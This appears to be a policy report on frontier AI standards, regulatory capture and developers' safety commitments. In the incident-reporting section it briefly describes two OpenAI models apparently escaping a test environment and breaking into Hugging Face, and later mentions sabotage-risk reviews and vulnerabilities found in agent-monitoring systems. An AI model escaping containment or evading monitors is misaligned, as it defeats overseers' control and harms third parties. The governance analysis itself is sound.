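By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing helps less than following a harmonised standard would, because the code doesn't give the presumption of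 conformity that a standard does.

### Should formal bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal bodies should not try to standardise frontier AI. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people from competing organisations, with fairness in language models as their test case. Formal bodies had a good reputation, but their procedures suited neither fast-moving technology nor questions about values. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in the UK.

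Wider participation also slowed the work. New members reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is long enough for ISO to complete a standard.

The IETF's protocols prevailed over ISO's on the internet, but Roberts and Ziosi argue against replacing the formal bodies for AI. Most AI standards, they argue, need outside pressure to spread, unlike internet protocols, and formal bodies already have links to governments and certifiers that can provide it. They also reject simply speeding up the formal bodies, because this could weaken the consensus that makes their standards respected and would still leave them slower than newer institutions.

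They propose that formal bodies write standards on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, and concentrate on processes and management. Industry groups and government AI institutes would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new model. For example, a standard might require developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, while a specification would list the tests. One document can cover both for shipping containers because their dimensions don't change every few months, as AI tests might.

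Disagreement over values is a smaller obstacle in frontier safety than in the fairness case. People disagree deeply about what is fair, but whether a model can explain how to make a toxin is mostly a factual question. How much risk is acceptable is still a question of values, though, and formal bodies are no better able than the IETF to settle it.

The proposal is weaker on who would write the specifications. Developers belong to many of the industry groups, and each developer has a reason to prefer tests that its own models pass. Government institutes have less of a conflict of interest, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak links with the formal bodies.

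### An incident report can be standardised now

The Code of Practice already contains most of a reporting format. A company gives the dates of the incident, the model involved, the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the company's response and the root cause. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The company has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

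The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would fit this format. OpenAI would name its two models, list Hugging Face as the victim, describe how the models got from the test environment to its platform, and say which safeguard failed. The same headings would work if a much more capable model did the same thing in 2028. Regulators could also compare reports from different developers and look for repeated causes, which is difficult when each company describes its incidents in its own way.

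A formal standard for incident reporting would also fill a gap. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO's general risk management standard and its AI version do not explicitly address incident reporting, whereas some developers' safety frameworks do. On ISO's 18-month schedule, a project that members approved in January 2027 could finish in July 2028.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as a reportable incident. A model that tries to leave its test environment and fails has caused no harm, but other developers would want to know about it. A company could also argue that the Act's duty does not cover models it hasn't released. A committee can deal with near misses by giving examples and adding a category for them, but only lawmakers can settle whether the duty covers unreleased models, and companies would still have reasons to keep quiet even with a good reporting format.

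### A dangerous-capability threshold can't be

Most published safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. To turn this into something like the helmet standard, a committee would have to specify the test, how hard the testers try, and the score that counts as dangerous.

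Laboratory trials with real novices are slow and expensive, so testers often use questions instead. In April 2025 researchers published a test of practical virology problems on which expert virologists averaged 22% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. If a committee had started an 18-month project in January 2024 to write a standard with the experts' score as the threshold, a model would have passed that threshold before the project finished. That alone would not be a failure, since crossing a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards. But once every leading model has crossed it, the test can't show which is more dangerous. Developers can also object that answering questions is different from working in a laboratory.

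The testers' effort matters just as much. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% in 50. Better instructions or extra software tools can also raise the 5% success rate. A developer that tests half-heartedly is therefore more likely to get a reassuring result. To prevent this, a standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the skill of the testers, just as a helmet standard specifies the speed of the drop.

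Choosing the appropriate score is even harder. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave out the reasons for their thresholds and don't explain how a test result translates into risk, which depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. A score of 44% on a virology test isn't enough to estimate how much more likely an attack has become, because that also depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them.

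From 2019 to early 2025, the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every seven months. If a dangerous ability grew at that rate, it would increase about sixfold during an 18-month standards project and about 35-fold during a 36-month one.

Agreement on evaluation methods is growing slowly. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described little scientific consensus on how to evaluate safety. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) still found developers using different methods. The AI Security Institute (2026), the UK government's testing body, reports that an international network of ten members completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The network's meeting that month also raised open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

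One objection is that a standard does not need settled science. Helmet standards set a test limit, though nobody believes that a helmet just under it is safe and one just over it is deadly, and a rough threshold for AI might likewise be better than none. But a rough threshold in a formal standard could last for years. If it also carried a presumption of conformity, a developer whose model scored just below it could rely on the standard even after experts decided that the test was too easy. A rough threshold is safer in a document that its authors can change within weeks.

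A formal standard can still set the procedure. It could require a developer to record how many attempts it made and with which tools, explain its threshold, repeat the tests after a major change and decide in advance what it will do if the model crosses that threshold. A government institute could keep the tests in a separate specification and update them. European law makes this awkward, because the Commission generally wants harmonised standards to refer to dated editions of other documents, so that the standards' content can't change after the Commission has checked it.

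### The UK's plan to start with practice

The UK's AI Security Institute has chosen to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The institute will work with developers and other governments' technical bodies, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

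Developers already have material to contribute. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change. A formal standard written now would either lock in these early ideas or be too vague to be useful, so the institute's order seems right.

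The plan's weakness is that it relies on developers to adopt the practices voluntarily, and a later standard would not change that by itself. A committee of British MPs wants more than voluntary adoption. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published in November, lists gaps in the UK's approach, including the government's lack of legal powers to access models and the absence of mandatory incident reporting.

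## Who controls the people who write and check standards?

The people who know most about testing frontier AI for dangerous abilities mostly work for the companies that have to pass the tests. Standards bodies and governments need their help, so some industry influence on safety norms is unavoidable and does not by itself prove capture. Evidence from other fields suggests that it helps to change who picks and pays the checkers and to re-check their work. The evidence for balancing committee seats is much weaker.

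### When does influence become capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule can be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public a few cents, so the firms organise and the public does not. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete seriously.

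Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars have been too quick to diagnose capture from this kind of pattern. They ask for three kinds of evidence: a defensible account of what the public interest required, a shift in policy from that interest towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift.

If a developer persuades a committee to drop a cyberattack test that the developer's model would have failed, the committee may have been captured, but it was right to drop the test if the test measured nothing useful. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the test reduced risk, and that the developer lobbied in order to weaken the standard and succeeded. This requirement protects honest committees from poorly supported accusations. But evidence of intent usually emerges only through leaks, lawsuits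 or official inquiries, so real capture can go unproven for years.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule is worse than it should be but still helps. A safety test that developers have weakened may therefore still be worth keeping.

An interested party can steer a rule-maker or checker in several ways.

| Route | How it works | What it could look like in frontier AI |
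|---|---|---|
| Paying for seats | Meetings cost fees, travel and staff time, so richer organisations attend more of them | A developer sends staff to every working group, and a charity sends one volunteer to one of them |
| Supplying the experts | The rule-maker has too few specialists and borrows them from the companies it oversees | A government institute depends on a developer's engineers to tell it how to test their model |
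| Controlling the draft | Whoever writes the first version decides what everyone else argues about | A company's own safety framework becomes the template for a standard |
| Stacking votes | Allies join shortly before a decision | A developer's business partners join a national committee |
| Choosing and paying the auditor | An auditor who finds too many faults loses the client | A developer hires the firm that certifies its safety tests |

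### Seats on the European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who said online that they took part (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

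Access to standard-setting depends partly on money. A company that pays a membership fee to a national standards body can ask to join that country's delegation, and a multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to share a line manager. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

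The count may exaggerate the corporate share, because people who sell services have more reason to advertise their committee work. But in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said there were more than 200 registered experts.

In February 2026 the European Commission gave the EU's ombudswoman a different account. It cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both accounts might be true if some of the "independents" are self-employed consultants, but outsiders can't check. The results are on a members-only platform, where the list of experts shows which national body appointed each person but not who employs them.

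Neither count shows capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because neither shows that the standards became weaker. In at least one case the Commission rejected a standard that companies already used, ruling that ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic holds a certificate, could not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. ISO is concerned with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

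Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in standard-setting. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the ombudsman called the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue, since harmonised standards are part of EU law. She closed the case in November with a request for more openness. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

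### Packing the vote on a document format

In 2006 Microsoft wanted international approval for OOXML, the file format of its Office programs. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, and many governments preferred software that used an international standard. Ecma International, an industry association, adopted OOXML and submitted it to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure. National bodies had five months to examine a text of about 6,000 pages and vote. Approval required two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

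Shortly before Sweden's national committee voted in August 2007, more than 20 companies joined it, most of them Microsoft business partners. The committee voted in favour. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners to offer marketing support to those that joined and voted yes. Microsoft said that this broke its policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained.

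The international vote on OOXML failed in September 2007, with 53% of the participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about 1,000 proposed changes, and settled most of them in a single written vote without discussion. Several countries then changed their positions, and OOXML passed with 75% in favour and 14% against. Four countries appealed, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

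The Swedish email is unusually good evidence of intent, but the attempt it documents had no effect because Sweden abstained. Showing that lobbying caused the final approval is much harder, because the text had changed in the meantime and IBM, which backed OpenDocument, had lobbied hard on the other side.

The safeguards in Sweden were also weaker than the annulment suggests. The institute said it annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once. Its rules allowed newcomers to pay a fee and vote immediately. An IETF chair could have ignored the newcomers unless they brought a new technical argument, but this safeguard depends on companies not being able to pressure the chair easily.

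### How an intelligence agency edited a cryptography standard

Encryption needs random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four methods for generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advises on protecting American ones.

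The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret internal number s. It outputs most of the digits of a number taken from sQ, and takes its next internal number from sP. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the next internal number and everything the generator will produce afterwards. Anyone who chose P and Q could have picked d first without anybody else being able to tell.

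In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. According to emails that NIST later released, the colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the weakness at a cryptography conference but did not accuse the NSA of exploiting it. NIST kept the method in its standard.

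In September 2013, newspapers reported on a memo leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. It described the agency as having become "sole editor" of the standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. NIST told users to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never confirmed that it kept the secret number that would let it predict the method's output, so the proof is incomplete, but the case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. Their definition concerns capture by industry, but an encryption standard should also be protected from intelligence agencies.

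A panel of outside experts that reviewed NIST's process in 2014 found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. Publishing the specification had helped outsiders find the flaw within about a year, but NIST did not act on it for six more years.

Frontier developers have a similar advantage over the EU's AI Office, because they draft many of the criteria it applies to them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points to OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This was the cautious choice, and a developer that counted refusals as failures would get a more reassuring score from the same test. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep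 a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them. Companies would still make the decisions, but they could no longer choose which ones to reveal.

### The regulator that relied on Boeing's engineers

A public regulator can depend on a company's experts as much as a standards body can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised aircraft makers' employees to do some of its certification work, because it could not hire enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft. The FAA itself appointed these engineers at Boeing until 2009. After that, Boeing chose them and its managers supervised them. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme and that the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of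 the authorised engineers who responded reported undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know this. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes.

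In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Delegation was not the whole cause, because deception can also defeat a regulator that does all its own checking. But the FAA would have been harder to fool with more of its own engineers on the project.

Boeing and its trade association had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it three weeks before the first crash. However, only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline since early 2009 under delegated certification, which makes it hard to argue that delegation always weakens safety. Aircraft makers usually lose a great deal when their products crash, and FAA staff and company engineers shared decades of knowledge about what makes an aircraft safe. Frontier AI has no comparable body of knowledge, so borrowed experts would have more freedom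 to decide what "safe" means.

After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers again, and banned companies from interfering with their work.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make checkers honest comes from a randomised trial in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to commission yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the state to disqualify auditors who cheated. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors probably could not have taken all the required measurements.

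Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It changed the old one in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
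- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

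Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. They were apparently inventing readings that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

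Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some cheating remained, since auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while repeat measurements found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors.

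Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The effect came mainly from water pollution, and the smaller change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and the estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

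That pattern fits how the state punished violations. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. In the compliance condition, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, but this mattered only because L, the loss that follows detection, was already large. An industry body that adopted the same audit system without penalties might get accurate reports but no change in behaviour.

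Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the package had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay mattered, but they had no randomised comparison to test this. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

For frontier AI, having a second team repeat an auditor's work suits test results better than overall verdicts. The second team could rerun a test for dangerous abilities on the same model with the same tools, just as it can measure the same chimney a week later. But an auditor who concludes that a developer's remaining risk is "acceptable" has given an opinion, and a second opinion that differs doesn't show that the first was dishonest.

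### Is one body easier to capture than many?

Cihon and colleagues point out that a single body is an easier target for lobbyists, but that having many bodies favours organisations with enough staff to take part in all of them. Capture of a single body also does more damage, because it affects everything that body controls. They cite corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as a sign that no institution is immune to capture.

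Large companies have a staffing advantage on the European committee. A charity with three staff might follow one working group properly, while a multinational can spread employees over several groups and several national delegations. The EU funds some representation of weaker interests, giving about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for work across all kinds of standards. The European Commission reports that such groups still struggle with how long the process takes and how much it costs, and that they think fragmented participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe.

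The 737 MAX case shows a benefit of having several regulators. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators then did their own review instead of relying on the FAA's. The foreign regulators could act independently because they had their own engineers and did not depend on Boeing's success the way American officials might.

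A second standards body added no protection in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, because ISO also adopted the method after the NSA promoted it there. Suppose three bodies each have a 30% chance of capture. If the chances are independent, all three are captured only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but if the bodies all depend on the same experts, the figure could be as high as 30%. The number of bodies therefore matters less than whether they have separate experts and funding. AI standards bodies are probably closer to the second case, because few people can test frontier models and many of them have worked for the leading developers.

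The opposite remedy is to concentrate power in a public body. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose that the European Commission use "common specifications" to take charge of digital standards that cause serious political disagreement. That would weaken the advantage of companies that can fill committees, but would also give lobbyists a single target. In February the Commission said it had no plans to write such specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

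### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The Gujarat package has the strongest support, because a randomised trial found that it made audits more honest and reduced pollution. For frontier AI, all developers could pay into a fund, as stockbrokers pay for their self-regulator FINRA, and an independent body could assign the testers and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Current practice is closer to Gujarat's old system. Developers usually choose which outside assessors to admit, and the six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors will choose and pay their own unless the detailed rules prevent it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there are few qualified testers, but central payment and repeat tests would still be possible.

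The evidence that rule-makers need their own experts is decent, but it comes only from individual cases. NIST and the FAA both got into trouble when they depended on people with an interest in the outcome, while the Commission's officials knew enough to reject an unsuitable ISO standard. Experts are expensive to hire because AI companies pay much more than governments, and those who come from industry may bring their old employers' assumptions.

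Disclosure takes little effort and makes other safeguards possible, since nobody can investigate a stacked committee without knowing who sits on it. But the long delay over Dual_EC_DRBG shows that disclosure can't replace a body willing to act. The Commission has refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards writers, because those rules would exclude AI companies. Its concern about exclusion is reasonable, but a rule requiring experts to name their employers and paying clients would not exclude anyone.

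Reserving or subsidising seats for civil society has the weakest evidence behind it. It may make a process fairer, and a well-informed consumer group can catch things that companies would prefer to ignore. But the European figures cover only who takes part, so they don't show whether a different mix of members would have written a safer standard.

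## Have frontier AI developers kept their own commitments?

Frontier AI developers have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or good for business, such as testing their models and describing what they can do. They have a poorer record on promises that outsiders can't check, such as guarding models against theft. The most demanding promise was to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped it. Outside assessors now work inside some of these companies, and one assessor has contradicted a company's account of its own risks.

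### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

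At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so about eight of the 20 signatories lacked one ten months after the deadline. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

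The leading developers' frameworks all use capability thresholds, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels, OpenAI calls "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. Under these frameworks, the developer withholds a model that passes a threshold if the safeguards aren't ready. According to Mengesha, the frameworks also name the people who decide and the documents they must have, such as a report on the model's capabilities. Mengesha thinks companies resist more precise triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and react to competitors.

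The content of the frameworks is fairly good, because they address the largest dangers and link test results to action. There is also some evidence that developers follow them even when doing so has drawbacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold in its framework. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

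Google was less transparent in the same year. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied this. The commitments had not defined "release", so outsiders couldn't settle the dispute.

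### How many of the 2023 promises can outsiders confirm?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

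The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Coin flips would match about half the time, so the commitments' wording left a lot to judgement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

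Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. All of them belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models directly.

Companies scored an average of 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual company scores imply 17%.) This is one of the most important safety commitments, because stolen weights could give people a dangerous model without any safeguards.

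The low scores do not prove that companies broke their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Some signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, also build mainly on other companies' models, so they have few model weights of their own to protect. Commitments that did not apply to a company could also inflate its score. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for marking AI-generated content, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%.

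A score based on public documents measures what a company has written. If two developers have equally poor security but one publishes a page describing an access control system that its staff routinely bypass, only that one gets a point. The score also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher (69%, against 45% for those who joined in September 2023) because their practices already fitted the commitments.

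### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, asks experts to grade the developers twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' answers to an optional survey. The table shows some of their grades beside the scores from Wang and colleagues.

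| Company | 2023 commitments (public evidence to end of 2024) | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Not a signatory | F | D | F |
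| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | F | F | F |

In the two columns of overall results, Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had done what it promised, while the reviewers assessed whether its practices are good enough. A company can therefore meet 80% of a modest set of promises and still get a C+. This suggests that the content of the 2023 commitments was a bigger weakness than compliance with them, at least among the leading developers.

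The grades are still the opinions of reviewers chosen by the institute, which has a position on the question. The reviewers also depend largely on what companies disclose. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines, which they called "moving goalposts". This finding depends less on judgement, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a published policy. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

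### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. A new version removed this commitment in February 2026. It separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

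Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had not followed with binding rules for everyone, as it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve the policy's strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable spy agencies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

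The main argument for the change is that rivals would not have stopped. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over policy and its ability to study the most capable models. Where one unsafe model is enough to cause harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon, one company's pause might delay the harm only briefly. The other developers' behaviour supports this argument, since three of them also weakened their pledges, and OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

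In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February change as evidence. According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, the statement received more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as some people who want AI development to go faster.

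The argument about rivals is strongest for a company that trails the leaders. A leading developer helps set the pace of the race, because its rivals are responding partly to its releases. A public promise to stop can also make it easier for a rival to stop. As in the assurance game, this depends on each developer's confidence that the others will stop too, and Anthropic's withdrawal reduced that confidence.

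The pledge was weaker than it looked, though, because a clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had none. It might be better for a developer to promise to pause if named rivals do the same and independent inspectors can confirm it. The developer would lose little if the rivals refused, and the rivals would know that a deal was available. Amodei's call in September for "pacing the frontier" was a step towards this, but it did not commit Anthropic to anything.

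The episode also shows how easily a developer can withdraw a promise. Breaching the old policy would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic could avoid a breach by changing the text, and it did so openly. Seven months later, its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so investors don't seem to have punished it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives the promises some legal force, but the companies still write the contents and can change them.

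### Assessors inside the companies

Outside groups first tested frontier models for specific abilities. OpenAI has let independent groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the groups testing GPT-5 looked at areas such as deception and cyberattacks.

METR has also checked companies' own accounts of their risks. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, with five passages that the public version left out, and other internal material, including a draft of an internal review. METR's staff also got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR 2026, appendix). METR used this evidence again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to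 revise the public version of that report. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a joint assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions from the public version, except where noted.

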